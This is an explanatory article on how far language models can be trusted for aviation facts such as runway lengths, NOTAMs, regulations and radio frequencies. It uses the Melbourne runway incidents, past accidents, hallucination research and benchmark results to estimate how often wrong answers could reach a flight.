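# Factual reliability of language models in aviation operations

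## Aviation's working documents and what a language model does with them

A language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a program that is trained on large amounts of text and produces an answer one piece at a time. Pilots, mechanics, air traffic controllers and dispatchers (the staff who plan flights from the ground) work from regulations, manuals and notices, so a program that can answer questions about them is appealing. Brooker and Hughes (2026), in *Pre-Flight*, describe growing interest in language models for aviation's business operations and ask whether anyone can trust the answers. In aviation, an answer is a factual error if it contradicts the document or data in force for the aircraft, place, operator and date in question.

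Runway 34 at Melbourne Airport is normally 3,657 metres long. During a resurfacing project in September 2023, the airport shortened it each night from 22:35 to 04:35, leaving 2,089 metres for take-off. On 7 September the crew of a Malaysia Airlines Airbus A330 calculated their take-off for the full length, and eleven days later the crew of a Bamboo Airways Boeing 787 did the same. Both aircraft lifted off past the temporary end of the runway, with people at work ahead of them, and flew on to their destinations. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB), the national accident investigator, reconstructed both flights in its final report, *Runway excursions on take-off* (2025). No language model was involved, and the pilots had the right notice in their briefing papers but missed what it meant.

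### The layers of documents

The most general layer is international and comes from ICAO, the International Civil Aviation Organization, a United Nations agency through which 193 countries cooperate on aviation. According to its *Annexes* catalogue, ICAO manages over 12,000 standards and recommended practices across 19 Annexes to its founding treaty and five sets of procedures. Annex 14, on aerodromes, defines four "declared distances" for a runway, and the ATSB gives all four for runway 34.

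| Declared distance | What it covers | Normally | During the works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take-off run available (TORA) | Runway suitable for the ground run of a take-off | 3,657 m | 2,089 m |
| Take-off distance available (TODA) | The take-off run plus any clearway, an area beyond it that aircraft can climb over | 3,837 m | 2,149 m |
| Accelerate-stop distance available (ASDA) | The take-off run plus any stopway, an area for stopping after an abandoned take-off | 3,717 m | 2,239 m |
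| Landing distance available (LDA) | Runway suitable for the ground run of a landing | 3,657 m | 2,089 m |

So even when no works are under way, the question "how long is the runway?" has three different answers, and the right one depends on what the pilot is about to do.

ICAO's standards reach pilots through national rules. ICAO leaves each state to interpret and implement the standards, and states publish lists of where they differ. One version of Australia's list, Airservices Australia's *Differences from ICAO Standards, Recommended Practices and Procedures* (2023), took effect on the day of the first overrun. It identifies each Annex by edition and amendment number. Some small differences matter. For example, ICAO's procedures include a set phrase for controllers, "length reduced to" so many metres, but the ATSB found no such phrase in the Australian manual's wording for works in progress.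 Someone who asked for the standard phrase and received ICAO's would have an accurate quotation from a document that Melbourne's controllers were not using.

National law comes next. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) makes most of the rules in Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations, certifies aircraft and approves their flight manuals. One of these rules, *§ 91.103 Preflight action*, requires every pilot in command to know, before any flight, the runway lengths at the airports they intend to use and the aircraft's take-off and landing distances (eCFR, the US government's continuously updated online edition of the code). The European Union's equivalent is EU regulation. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) drafts much of it for the European Commission to adopt, and also certifies aircraft designs.

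Airlines must also leave a safety margin. Under eCFR's *§ 121.195 Airplanes*, a turbine-powered airliner may take off only if it could stop at its destination within 60 percent of the runway's "effective length", which eCFR's *Airplane Performance Operating Limitations* defines to account for obstacles on the approach. If forecasts indicate a wet or slippery runway, a jet normally needs 115 percent of the length that the dry rule requires. If a US airline sent a jet to Melbourne during the works, and all 2,089 metres counted as effective length, the landing distance in the jet's flight manual could be no more than 1,253 metres for a dry runway (0.6 × 2,089), or 1,090 metres if rain was likely (0.6 × 2,089 ÷ 1.15). Section 91.103, which also covers private pilots, contains no such margin, so the same runway can be long enough for one pilot and too short for another in an identical aircraft.

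Each airline adds its own manuals and data. At Melbourne the pilots calculated take-off performance on tablets, choosing the runway from a list their airline had coded in advance. The list included entries for the full length of runway 34, the shortened runway, and a start from a taxiway partway along. Both crews chose the full length. For the A330, the software then gave reduced engine thrust and a distance of 3,463 metres to accelerate, abandon the take-off and stop, but only 2,239 metres were available. The entry for the shortened runway would have given full thrust and a stopping distance, including the acceleration, of 2,047 metres.

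Other documents belong to a particular aircraft, and the FAA's handbook for pilots describes them in the chapter *Flight Manuals and Other Documents*. The flight manual, which for most light aircraft built after 1975 is also the Pilot's Operating Handbook (POH), contains the limits, procedures and performance figures. Its title page must carry the aircraft's serial number and registration, and a copy without them is for general study only. Manufacturers also produce a similar-looking "information manual" for each model, but they do not keep it current and pilots may not substitute it for the flight manual. A search for a stall speed could therefore return the wrong manual.

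Two aeroplanes of the same model with the same equipment failure may come under different procedures. Suppose a pilot of a small piston aeroplane finds before a daytime flight that the position lights don't work. If the operator has no minimum equipment list (a list of what may be broken when the aircraft leaves), the pilot follows a provision of Title 14 and checks whether the aircraft's design, a regulation or a safety order requires the lights. If none does, and the aircraft is safe without them, the pilot can switch them off, label the switch and go. If the FAA has authorised a list for that operator and that registration number, the pilot must follow the list instead.

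Mechanics face the same problem with more documents. They should work from the manufacturer's current maintenance manual, and the owner must also comply with airworthiness directives, the FAA's legally binding orders to correct unsafe conditions. A directive might require an inspection every 50 flying hours, with no leeway unless the directive allows it. Inspection requirements also depend on how the aircraft is used. A light aircraft flown for pleasure needs an inspection every 12 months, and the same aircraft also needs one every 100 flying hours if it carries passengers for hire.

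Data is the shortest-lived layer. Countries coordinate changes to aeronautical information on a 28-day cycle under an ICAO system called AIRAC, which Flying's *A Date with AIRAC* explains for instrument pilots. But the FAA moved its charts for visual flying to a 56-day cycle, according to AOPA's *VFR charts to go on 56-day cycle starting February 25*. Changes that cannot wait go out as NOTAMs, short official notices of a temporary change or hazard, such as a closed runway. Airports also broadcast a recording of current weather and runway information, and label each new version with the next letter of the alphabet. On the night of the second overrun, version Oscar listed runway 34 as closed until 22:35. Version Papa, on the air from 22:34, gave the runway's take-off run as 2,089 metres. So the correct answer to the runway question at 22:30 was that runway 34 was closed, and at 22:40 it was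 2,089 metres.

These documents come in formats of very different ages. Brooker and Hughes describe message structures from the 1960s used alongside modern geographic data, and maintenance records kept as scans of paper with ink signatures.

### How a model arrives at an answer

OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* describes training as repeated practice at prediction. The model receives an unfinished sentence ("Instead of turning left, she turned...") and predicts the next word. Its early predictions are close to random. Over millions of sentences, training adjusts a large set of numbers, called weights, to improve the predictions. The finished model consists of those weights and the code that uses them, and contains no library of documents. OpenAI's *Our approach to data and AI* (2024) calls such models "learning machines, not databases". A model can still occasionally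 repeat a passage from its training text, most often one that appeared on many websites. Answers are also partly random, so the same question can produce different answers.

A model that answers the runway question from its training alone produces a likely continuation. The figure 3,657 has probably appeared on many pages over many years, and 2,089 in notices about a few weeks of night work, so the model is likely to answer 3,657. That is correct for most of the day. A dispatcher instead opens the current NOTAMs for Melbourne and finds an entry with a start and an end time, which she can show to the captain. If there is no entry, she can see that too. A model's fluent text looks much the same whether or not it is based on current information.

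Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* page gives January 2026 as the end of the model's training data and 9 June 2026 as its release date. More than four 28-day cycles passed between the two, and the US government amended Title 14 again on 27 May. Anthropic warns in *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* that its models may not have accurate information about events after their cutoff dates. Developers can narrow this gap with retrieval, which means searching a document collection for relevant passages and giving them to the model before it answers.

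### Error, accuracy, reliability and assurance

A model that gives 3,657 metres for a take-off at 23:44 on 7 September 2023 makes a factual error, even though the number comes from a genuine chart. An answer of 3,120 metres, which has no basis in any source, would be both a factual error and a hallucination. The hallucination may be easier to catch, since a pilot who has flown from Melbourne would expect 3,657.

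Benchmark accuracy is the share of a fixed set of test questions that a model answers correctly. The *Pre-Flight* benchmark has 300 multiple-choice questions on aviation operations, and each model was tested once. In the results of 29 June 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored highest, with 248 correct answers (82.7 percent). An examiner who turned the runway question into a test item would need one option that always stayed correct, and would presumably choose 3,657 metres. A model could then be marked correct for giving the same answer that sent two airliners past the end of the runway. Brooker and Hughes themselves caution against treating a high score as evidence that a model is fit for deployment, partly because multiple-choice questions measure recognition rather than operational judgement.

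Reliability is the probability that a system performs correctly each time someone uses it, under stated conditions. For the runway question, the conditions might be that the model receives the current NOTAMs, that pilots word the question however they like, and that some runways have works on them. Small failure rates add up over many uses. Melbourne had about 30 departures a night during the shortened-runway hours. If each crew asked the question once, and the model were right 99 percent of the time with independent errors, at least one crew would get a wrong length on about one night in four (1 − 0.99³⁰ ≈ 0.26).

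An accuracy score also doesn't show whether a model fails on the same questions each time. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) draw on aviation and nuclear engineering to measure four properties of AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. They measure consistency over repeated runs, robustness to changes in wording or conditions, predictability of failure, and the severity of harm when an agent fails. For consistency, they run each task several times, take the success rate p, and average (2p − 1)² over all the tasks. Two models could each score 80 percent on a hundred runway questions but differ in consistency. If the first is always right on 80 questions and always wrong on the 20 that involve runway works, its consistency is 1, and an airline that found the pattern could forbid its use for runways with works.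 If the second is right four times in five on every question, its consistency is 0.36, and restricting which questions it is asked would not help. A model that was wrong every time would also score 1, so the measure is useful only alongside accuracy. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models and found that recent gains in capability had brought only small improvements in reliability. Such figures apply to the test that produced them. The review *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) notes that rankings of agents change with the sample of tasks and their mix of difficulty.

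Assurance is the planned work and evidence that justify confidence that a system is safe enough for its intended use. Aviation demands more of it where a failure could do more harm. A measurement of a model's reliability could be one piece of that evidence. For a model that answers the runway question, an assessor would also want to know how quickly a new NOTAM reaches it, what it does when the notice is missing, who checks the number before it goes into the take-off calculation, and which tests the supplier repeats for each new version.

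Melbourne Airport's operator had documented 28 risk mitigations for its works, and the ATSB found that the works documentation addressed the relevant national requirements and ICAO procedures. But the operator had not recorded how, or how well, each precaution would prevent a particular event such as an overrun. After the first overrun, it lowered its rating of the recorded broadcast as a safeguard. The A330's crew had listened to that broadcast and written down the weather. The broadcast also included the words "reduced runway length in operation".

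## How a wrong answer reaches a flight

A wrong answer from a language model does no harm until someone acts on it. Before then, a colleague, another document or the aircraft's equipment may expose the mistake. The likelihood of catching the mistake, and the damage it could do if missed, depend on what the person is using the answer for.

### Present and proposed uses

Office work usually leaves the most time to notice a mistake. The FAA's *Generative AI Tools and Services* sets an interim policy on how the agency's staff and contractors may use generative AI (language models and similar systems that produce text or images). An error in a draft letter is mostly an embarrassment, but some paperwork determines who may fly. A June 2025 presidential order directed the FAA to start using AI to help review drone operators' requests for waivers from its rules, as Autonomy Global's *When the AI on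 Your Drone Waiver Application Meets the AI* explains. A reviewer who trusted a wrong summary of a request could approve a dangerous flight.

Passengers use chatbots too. Davis (2026), in *Don't let poor AI information lead you astray*, thinks the flight attendant on the intercom is probably more reliable than a chatbot. A passenger who believes the chatbot instead may miss a connection, but the mistake doesn't affect how the crew flies the aircraft.

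In training, an instructor or examiner has a chance to correct a wrong answer before it matters. The US Air Force is developing a chatbot for student pilots (Hadley, 2026, *Air Force Developing AI Chatbot for Student Pilots*). iPad Pilot News' *Can AI Brief Your Next Flight?* suggests that explaining procedures and preparing for tests may be the safest uses of AI in aviation. That seems right for a single flight, but a student who learns a wrong rule may apply it for years.

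Most of the new products help people plan flights, where a wrong answer can reach the cockpit within hours. Jeppesen ForeFlight's *ForeFlight's Newest Feature ClearNOTAMs Brings Clarity to Critical Flight Information* (2026) announces that ForeFlight, a planning and chart app for pilots, will rewrite every NOTAM in plain English. The rewrite becomes the main text the pilot sees, and the coded original is a tap away. The company refers only to "AI models", but this is the kind of work language models do. ForeFlight also connects to ChatGPT and Claude, so pilots can ask either model about the weather, aircraft performance and briefing for a particular flight, using live data from their ForeFlight accounts.

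Airline dispatchers have similar tools. The Weather Company offered them a trial version of Smart NOTAMs in 2025, AviationPros reported in *The Weather Company Debuts Smart NOTAMs to Save Time in the Cockpit*. The software rewrites notices in plain language and puts the essential ones first, according to FLYING Magazine's *Here's a Way for Pilots to Avoid NOTAM Fatigue*. The ranking adds a second source of error, because a dispatcher might miss a runway closure that the software ranked too low.

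Some planning tools give advice as well as information. iPad Pilot News tried three on a flight from Ohio to Oshkosh, Wisconsin. PilotGPT, an assistant for pilots, identified thunderstorms as the main risk and recommended against leaving later in the day. WxBrief compared the forecast with the pilot's own weather limits and left the decision to the pilot. PreFlightIQ listed individual risks and graded each from green to red, or as unknown. A pilot can check a stated wind speed against the forecast in seconds, but checking a recommendation takes longer because the pilot has to work out which facts it depends on.

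A maintenance error can affect every flight until somebody finds it. Aviation Week reported that GE Aerospace has a prototype generative AI assistant that searches the maintenance records of leased aircraft, and McKinsey's *The generative AI opportunity in airline maintenance* proposes assistants that would help mechanics find faults and write up repairs. If an assistant overlooked an airworthiness directive, an unsafe part could stay in service. The chief executive of FL Technics, a maintenance company, said in AeroXplorer's *FL Technics CEO on Why AI Can't Replace Human Engineers* that AI can only supply documents and information, and a certified engineer must still sign off the work. That sign-off protects against the assistant's errors much better if the engineer checks the manual itself rather than only the assistant's version of it.

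Pilots may have only seconds to check anything in the cockpit. Much of the AI there is not a language model. Daedalean's PilotEye uses cameras to spot hazards such as other aircraft, and Merlin Pilot is meant to act as a virtual safety pilot and later to fly autonomously (Siff, 2026, *AI Comes to the Cockpit*). Archer Aviation's ZEE turns controllers' radio calls into text. ForeFlight is testing it on recordings, but the companies have released no accuracy figures (Ryan, 2026, *ForeFlight to Add AI-Powered ATC Transcriptions*). Researchers at Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University cut a separate system's word error rate from about 80 percent to less than 15 percent. At 15 percent, if errors are independent, a ten-word instruction would contain at least one wrong word about 80 percent of the time (1 − 0.85¹⁰). Many of those errors would be harmless, but a wrong digit in an altitude could be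 dangerous.

Air traffic control is where a single error could affect the most aircraft, and the largest programme there is mainly for prediction. The FAA has given Air Space Intelligence an $875 million contract for SMART, a system meant to foresee congestion and prevent it with small changes to schedules and routes, according to NPR's *The FAA wants to reboot the nation's airspace* (2026). Alaska Airlines' dispatchers already use the company's software, and a manager there described it to NPR as a "decision-making aid". Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy has said that AI will at first give controllers information and leave decisions to them. He also said the tools under consideration differ from the advanced general-purpose models that worry people (Ryan, *Duffy*, 2026). A bad prediction from such a system could send traffic towards a storm or cause delays, but controllers would still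 be responsible for keeping aircraft apart.

### From question to consequence

In AOPA's *AI in Flight*, Cade Halle, a manager at the US pilots' association, described in 2025 how he asked ChatGPT to plan a long trip that he flew in a Cessna 182 from Frederick, Maryland, to Buckeye, Arizona. He asked it to take account of fuel, terrain, airspace, weather and NOTAMs. Its fuel figures were good, and it allowed for the winds and was "strikingly accurate" about how far he could safely fly on each leg. But it gave wrong radio frequencies for several of the suggested stops, and its route went straight through several restricted areas in southern New Mexico.

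Halle asked ChatGPT a broad question, so the answer contained dozens of separate facts, and the correct ones gave no indication of which others were wrong. He expected it to handle frequencies more easily than fuel. He also planned the whole flight by hand, and he thinks the problems could easily have gone unnoticed if he hadn't. A pilot relying on the answer would have tuned a radio or followed a line on a map, with consequences that depended on which fact was wrong. Halle doesn't say which version of ChatGPT he used, and one flight isn't enough to estimate an error rate, but his account shows that a single answer can be right about some facts and wrong about others.

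The errors also differ in how easily a pilot would catch them. A pilot who draws a route on a chart will see right away if it crosses restricted airspace. In one case, ChatGPT gave a navigation aid's frequency as the one pilots use to tell each other their positions at an airport without a working control tower. The pilot would probably have caught that error, because an aircraft's voice radio normally can't tune to navigation frequencies. A voice frequency from another airport is more dangerous, because the radio can tune to it and the pilot hears nothing unusual.

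Flight Safety Australia published a pilot's account of using the wrong radio frequency, in a case that involved no language model. The pilot made the standard calls while approaching an airfield, heard no reply and assumed that cloud had kept everyone else away. The pilot realised the radio was on the wrong frequency only after landing, when another aircraft appeared on a taxiway. CASA, Australia's aviation safety regulator, describes another pilot who broadcast on the wrong frequency because of out-of-date navigation data and had a close call after take-off.

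Some errors are omissions, which leave the pilot no false statement to catch. ForeFlight suggests that pilots could have ChatGPT or Claude fetch a briefing every two hours and report only what has changed. In its example, the crosswind has risen from 8 to 11 knots and there is a new flight restriction 20 miles south of the route. If the model left out the restriction, the pilot would read a correct sentence about the wind and see no reason to look further. To find the omission, the pilot would have to reread the full briefing, which the feature is meant to make unnecessary.

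A plain-English NOTAM can have the same problem. Suppose a summary of the Melbourne notice gave the shortened runway length but left out the hours. A pilot departing at noon might notice that the figure was too short for a runway with no works on it, and so have a reason to open the original notice. If the summary left out the shortening instead, the normal length would look fine, and the pilot would have little reason to check the original, even though it was one tap away in both cases.

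The Flight Safety Foundation's *Data and AI for Operational Safety* (2026), a report on a meeting of about 240 aviation professionals, recommends that AI systems answer "I don't know" when confidence is too low and refer the case to a person. It also recommends running AI alongside existing methods at first and comparing the results. Halle did this on a small scale. This approach saves no time while both methods are in use.

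### Counting the errors that get through

A rough estimate needs four numbers:

Expected uncaught safety-relevant errors = questions × share bearing on safety × error rate × share not caught

In a hypothetical airline, staff ask a model 1,000 questions a day, 200 of which bear on safety. The model gets 2 percent of those 200 wrong, which makes four errors a day. If staff catch 95 percent of these errors, they miss an average of 0.2 a day, or one every five days.

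The first row of this table repeats that estimate, and the others change one or two of its figures. All of them are illustrative.

| Case | Questions a day | Share bearing on safety | Error rate | Share not caught | Uncaught errors a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting figures | 1,000 | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.2 |
| The model is worse at safety questions | 1,000 | 0.2 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.6 |
| A better model, but staff check less | 1,000 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.2 |
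| Nobody checks | 1,000 | 0.2 | 0.02 | 1 | 4 |

The error rate has to be the rate for questions that bear on safety. An average over all questions could hide a much worse record on runway lengths behind a good one on baggage rules. The third row matters for anyone planning to fix the problem with a better model. If the error rate halves but people become half as careful, the aircraft is no safer. (Whether people do relax in this way is a question about automation bias.)

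An airline could get the number of questions from its logs and have experts judge a sample to estimate the next two figures. The share of errors not caught is harder to find, because an uncaught error looks like a correct answer to everyone involved. The airline would have to plant known errors and count how many its staff reported, or compare old answers with the documents in force at the time.

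The result is also an average, and real errors may come in clusters. When thirty pilots each ask their own question, one wrong answer usually affects one flight, but if a service shows all thirty the same summary of a NOTAM, one mistake in it reaches every flight. The expected number of wrong readings could be the same in both cases, but in the second they would all happen on the same night at the same airport.

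Not every uncaught error causes an accident, so estimating the accident rate requires a fifth number, the share of uncaught errors that end in harm. This share is probably small for most kinds of error. Both crews at Melbourne used the wrong runway length, and nobody was hurt. Formal safety assessment accounts for this by grading failures according to their worst effects.

### Three accidents with one wrong fact

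Adding checks would quickly reduce the share of errors missed if the checks were independent. Two checks that each missed 5 percent of errors would together miss only 0.25 percent. Three accidents from long before ChatGPT show why aviation can't count on checks being independent.

On 23 July 1983 an Air Canada Boeing 767, later known as the Gimli Glider, left Montreal for Edmonton by way of Ottawa. Its fuel gauges were not working, so ground staff measured the fuel by hand and found 7,682 litres in the tanks. The flight needed 22,300 kilograms. Staff and crew converted litres to kilograms by multiplying by 1.77, which is the weight of a litre of the fuel in pounds. The correct factor was about 0.8. They calculated that the tanks already held 13,597 kilograms, so they added about 4,900 litres when the aircraft needed about 20,000. Both engines stopped in flight. The pilots glided to a former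 air force base at Gimli, Manitoba, and all 69 people on board survived.

Several safeguards had failed by then. The airline's minimum equipment list prohibited the flight without working fuel gauges, but the captain believed that maintenance staff had authorised it. The 767 was Air Canada's first metric aircraft, and the airline had not made clear who was responsible for calculating its fuel. At Ottawa the crew had the tanks measured again, but the new calculation also used the 1.77 conversion factor. The flight computer showed enough fuel because the crew had entered the wrong total.

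American Airlines Flight 965 was descending towards Cali, Colombia, on the night of 20 December 1995, when its crew accepted a late change of runway. They wanted to fly towards a radio beacon called Rozo, which their chart identified by the letter R. The Boeing 757's navigation computer stored Rozo under its full name, so entering R brought up a list of other beacons, with Romeo, near Bogotá, at the top. A pilot chose the first entry, and the aircraft turned left towards Bogotá, more than 100 nautical miles away across the mountains. It hit a mountain, killing 159 of the 163 people on board.

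The airline required both pilots to agree on a course change before making it, but the Cali crew did not. The controller had no radar and couldn't see the turn. When the ground proximity warning sounded, the pilots tried to climb, but they had left the speedbrakes extended from the descent. The chart and the computer each had a valid entry for R, but the entries referred to different beacons. A language model that draws on two documents with different naming rules could confuse entries in the same way.

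The crew of Air New Zealand Flight 901 relied on route information that was correct when they were briefed but out of date when they flew. The flight was a sightseeing trip to Antarctica on 28 November 1979. At a briefing 19 days earlier, the pilots had seen a route down McMurdo Sound, over flat sea ice. Hours before departure, airline staff changed the coordinates of the last waypoint, believing they were making a small correction. The change moved the waypoint about 27 nautical miles, and the new route led over Mount Erebus, a volcano about 3,800 metres high. Nobody told the crew. They descended to give their passengers a view, and in the flat polar light the rising slope looked like level ice. The DC-10 struck the mountain, killing all 257 people on board.

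The crew had entered the coordinates correctly. Checking them against the printed flight plan could not reveal the change, because the plan contained the new coordinates too, but checking them against the briefed route might have. The ground proximity warning sounded only about six seconds before impact. People still argue about another barrier, the minimum safe altitude. The first official investigation blamed the captain's decision to continue at low level when the crew was unsure of its position. A later Royal Commission under Justice Peter Mahon put the main blame on the airline for changing the route without telling the crew.

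At Ottawa and over Antarctica, the most obvious check relied on the same wrong or unexpected number as what it was checking. Asking a language model to confirm its own answer can have the same weakness, particularly if it reads the same outdated manual both times. Jeppesen ForeFlight says that ClearNOTAMs includes extensive automated cross-checks. Their value depends on how they work, since a program that compares every date and distance in the summary with the coded notice could catch errors that a check by a similar model would miss.

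### What the incident record contains

Nine keyword searches found no accident report or voluntary incident report that identifies a language model as a factor. The searches did not cover the full databases of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator, or the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), NASA's voluntary reporting program. Searching those databases directly could find such reports.

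They did find other kinds of incidents. After the Air India crash of June 2025, fake investigation reports spread on social media, including one that attributed the crash to moisture in the Boeing 787's electrical system. The Air Current judged them almost certainly AI-generated in *AI slop fills the information void of Air India crash investigation*, and its staff used ChatGPT to produce similar fictional reports with NTSB investigation numbers. Another incident involved a leak rather than a wrong answer. In May 2026 the NTSB suspended public access to its investigation files because people had used AI to reconstruct protected cockpit audio from published images of the sound, according to OECD's *AI Reconstructs and Leaks Protected Cockpit Audio from UPS Crash* (2026).

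The closest cases to a wrong answer reaching a flight are complaints from users. Halle's is the most detailed. A reader of iPad Pilot News wrote that PilotGPT had given an odd altitude for a flight from Atlanta to Dallas, presumably meaning an odd number of thousands of feet. US rules generally assign even thousands to westbound flights on instruments. Neither account describes an error that affected a flight.

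The lack of reports is weak evidence that such errors are rare. Reporting is often voluntary, and CHIRP, the UK's confidential reporting programme, has no legal power to require it. General aviation pilots, who fly mostly private and light aircraft, sent ASRS about 53,000 reports in three years, according to NASA's *A General Aviation Snapshot* (2025). That was 16 percent of the total, which implies about 330,000 reports overall. A pilot who called on the wrong frequency might describe the frequency and the other aircraft in detail but not mention where the number came from, and a keyword search for "ChatGPT" would then miss the report.

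The illustrative airline would have 73 uncaught errors a year. Suppose that one in a hundred led someone to file a report, and that one in four of those reports mentioned the model. The airline would then average about 0.18 reports a year that mentioned the model (73 × 0.01 × 0.25), and the chance of finding none in a given year would be about 83 percent. Most years would therefore have no such reports, even with an uncaught error every five days.

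The products are also new (ClearNOTAMs came out in the summer of 2026), and investigations can take years. The ATSB published its final report on the Melbourne take-offs in 2025, about two years after they happened. A fatal accident is harder to miss than a wrong frequency, so the lack of known cases is some evidence that chatbot errors haven't caused many deaths so far. But even after a fatal accident, investigators would need to look at the pilot's phone or tablet to learn that a wrong number had come from a chatbot.

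## Why models get aviation facts wrong, with and without the documents

Cade Halle expected ChatGPT to handle radio frequencies better than fuel on his trip to Arizona, but it handled fuel better. Research on how models err offers a likely reason. Fuel consumption follows a pattern, since an aircraft burns more on a longer leg or in a stronger headwind. There is almost no pattern to frequencies. An airfield's name and location don't reveal whether its pilots talk on 122.8 or 123.0 megahertz, so a model that answers from memory must have retained that particular fact.

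### Answers from memory

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) study such "arbitrary facts" in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, with birthdays as their main example. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong.

Kalai and colleagues begin their explanation with pretraining, when a model learns to imitate a large body of text. Anyone with a model that produced only true statements could also use it to sort true statements from false ones, by checking which ones it rates as probable, so producing true statements is at least as hard as sorting them. They prove that a model's error rate is, roughly, at least twice the rate at which it would missort an even mix of true and false statements. No sorter can do well on birthdays that never appeared in its training text, so the model will also make errors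 when it states them.

A method that goes back to Alan Turing can estimate how many facts a model has missed. In a random sample, the share of items that appear exactly once approximates the chance that the next item will be new. If 20 percent of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a freshly pretrained model should get at least about 20 percent of birthdays wrong. This estimate assumes that the model is calibrated, meaning that statements it rates at 70 percent are right about 70 percent of the time. Pretraining tends to produce calibrated models. The estimate weakens when a question has few possible wrong answers, because guesses succeed more often. For aviation, the result suggests that models answering from memory will do worst on facts that few pages mention, such as the radio frequency of a small airfield or a limit for a rare aircraft.

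A claim can also be common and wrong. *Innovation* (2026), which builds on an earlier version of this theory, points out that the theory has no separate notion of truth and counts whatever the source documents contain as fact. A repealed rule that a hundred websites still carry therefore counts as a fact. A model that repeats the rule to a pilot has imitated its training text correctly but made a factual error.

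Developers train a model further after pretraining, partly to reduce false statements, but the tests they use to compare models can reward guessing. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". Suppose two models each answer 240 questions correctly on a 300-question test with four options per question. The first guesses at random on the other 60, gets 15 more right on average, and scores 85 percent. The second declines to answer those 60 and scores 80 percent. The first model ranks higher, although it gives 45 wrong answers on average and the second gives none.

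They propose telling the model a confidence threshold, t, and subtracting t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. A correct answer earns one point and "I don't know" earns zero. If the model's chance of being right is p, its expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is above zero only when p is greater than t, so a model gains by answering only when its confidence exceeds the threshold. The penalty is 1 point at a threshold of 50 percent, 3 points at 75 percent (the paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3) and 9 points at 90 percent. With a penalty of 1, the guessing model's score falls to 210 points (255 − 45), while the declining model keeps its 240. With a penalty of 9, the guessing model's score falls to −150.

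Ideally, the penalty for a wrong answer would reflect the harm that answer could do. Kalai and colleagues consider this impractical for general benchmarks, because the harm depends on who is asking and why. But an airline knows its users, so it could set a higher confidence threshold for runway lengths than for baggage rules.

### How often the latest models are wrong

*AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a general test from Artificial Analysis, already penalises wrong answers. It asks factual questions about business, the humanities, science, health, law and software. Its net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, with no penalty for declining to answer. In December 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 79 percent right and a net score of 67, so it answered about 12 percent wrongly and declined or only partly answered the remaining 9 percent. The wrong-answer rate can be calculated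 the same way for two models that led the *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard on accuracy at earlier dates.

| Model | Test version | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Original | 57% | 37% | 6% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Original | 67% | 24% | 9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | v1.1 | 79% | 12% | 9% |

Version 1.1 dropped questions that had become too easy, and most models score lower on it, so the table probably understates the improvement. Wrong answers have fallen by about two-thirds, mostly because the models now get more questions right, since they decline only slightly more often. When Fable 5.2 did not give a right answer, it gave a wrong one more than half the time (12 of 21).

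Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, by contrast, has a "hallucination rate" of 4 percent, which Artificial Analysis defines as the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct. No model got more than 79 percent right, so Gemini failed to give a right answer to at least 21 percent of the questions, but it gave a wrong answer to no more than about 4 percent of the whole test. A dispatcher might prefer that to higher accuracy. But a model can also get a low hallucination rate by answering very little. In one of the Artificial Analysis leaderboards from before Fable 5.2, a tiny model, MiniCPM5-1B, had the lowest rate, at 1 percent.

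Suppliers' own figures need similar care. OpenAI's launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra first gave a hallucination rate of 4.2 percent. By the end of the afternoon, OpenAI had changed that figure to 2 percent and the rate for the older GPT-5.6 Sol from 12.2 to 9.4 percent, according to Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026). OpenAI said its changes were fixes that gave its best estimate of performance, and later changed the metric again. An airline that copied the first figure into a safety assessment would have had an outdated number within hours.

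### What errors look like in aviation

A general test has one right answer per question, but in aviation the right answer can depend on the flight, as at Melbourne.

In the simplest case, a model gives an answer that is correct for another country, such as telling a French pilot to use oxygen at the altitudes set in US law. It can also give an answer that is correct for a different version of the same aircraft. *Reducing Technician Search Burden* (Ha, Islam and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant for mechanics built on the Cessna 172 maintenance manual, but that manual covers aircraft from 1996 onwards. A mechanic working on a Cessna 172 from the 1970s needs a different manual, but might ask "how do I remove the antenna on a 172?" without giving the aircraft's year.

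Superseded editions stay online for years. The British Gliding Association's *Non-Commercial Air Operations with Other-Than Complex Motor-Powered Aircraft* (2016) reproduces the EU's private-flying rules as they stood in about May 2016. EASA's official collection, *Easy Access Rules for Air Operations* (2026), reached Revision 24 in March 2026, and that revision alone added one new regulation and two sets of changes to EASA's guidance.

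Models also present common practice as a requirement. One question in the *Pre-Flight* benchmark asks where ground staff must put safety cones around a parked aircraft. The source manual requires only one, under the tail on arrival, and leaves the rest to industry recommendations or the airline. All 31 models in Brooker and Hughes' detailed analysis got the question wrong, nearly all by choosing a cone at each wingtip. Ground staff commonly put cones there, so an experienced reader might well accept the answer.

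A correct number with the wrong unit can be dangerous. EASA's *NCO.OP.100 Use of aerodromes and operating sites*, a page of the private-flying rules, includes a table for instrument approaches that gives decision heights in feet and the required visibility along the runway in metres. The decision height is where the pilot must abandon the approach unless the runway or its lights are in sight. For a decision height of 200 feet and no approach lights, the pilot needs at least 1,200 metres of visibility. If a model wrote "1,200 feet", it would cut the requirement to 366 metres.

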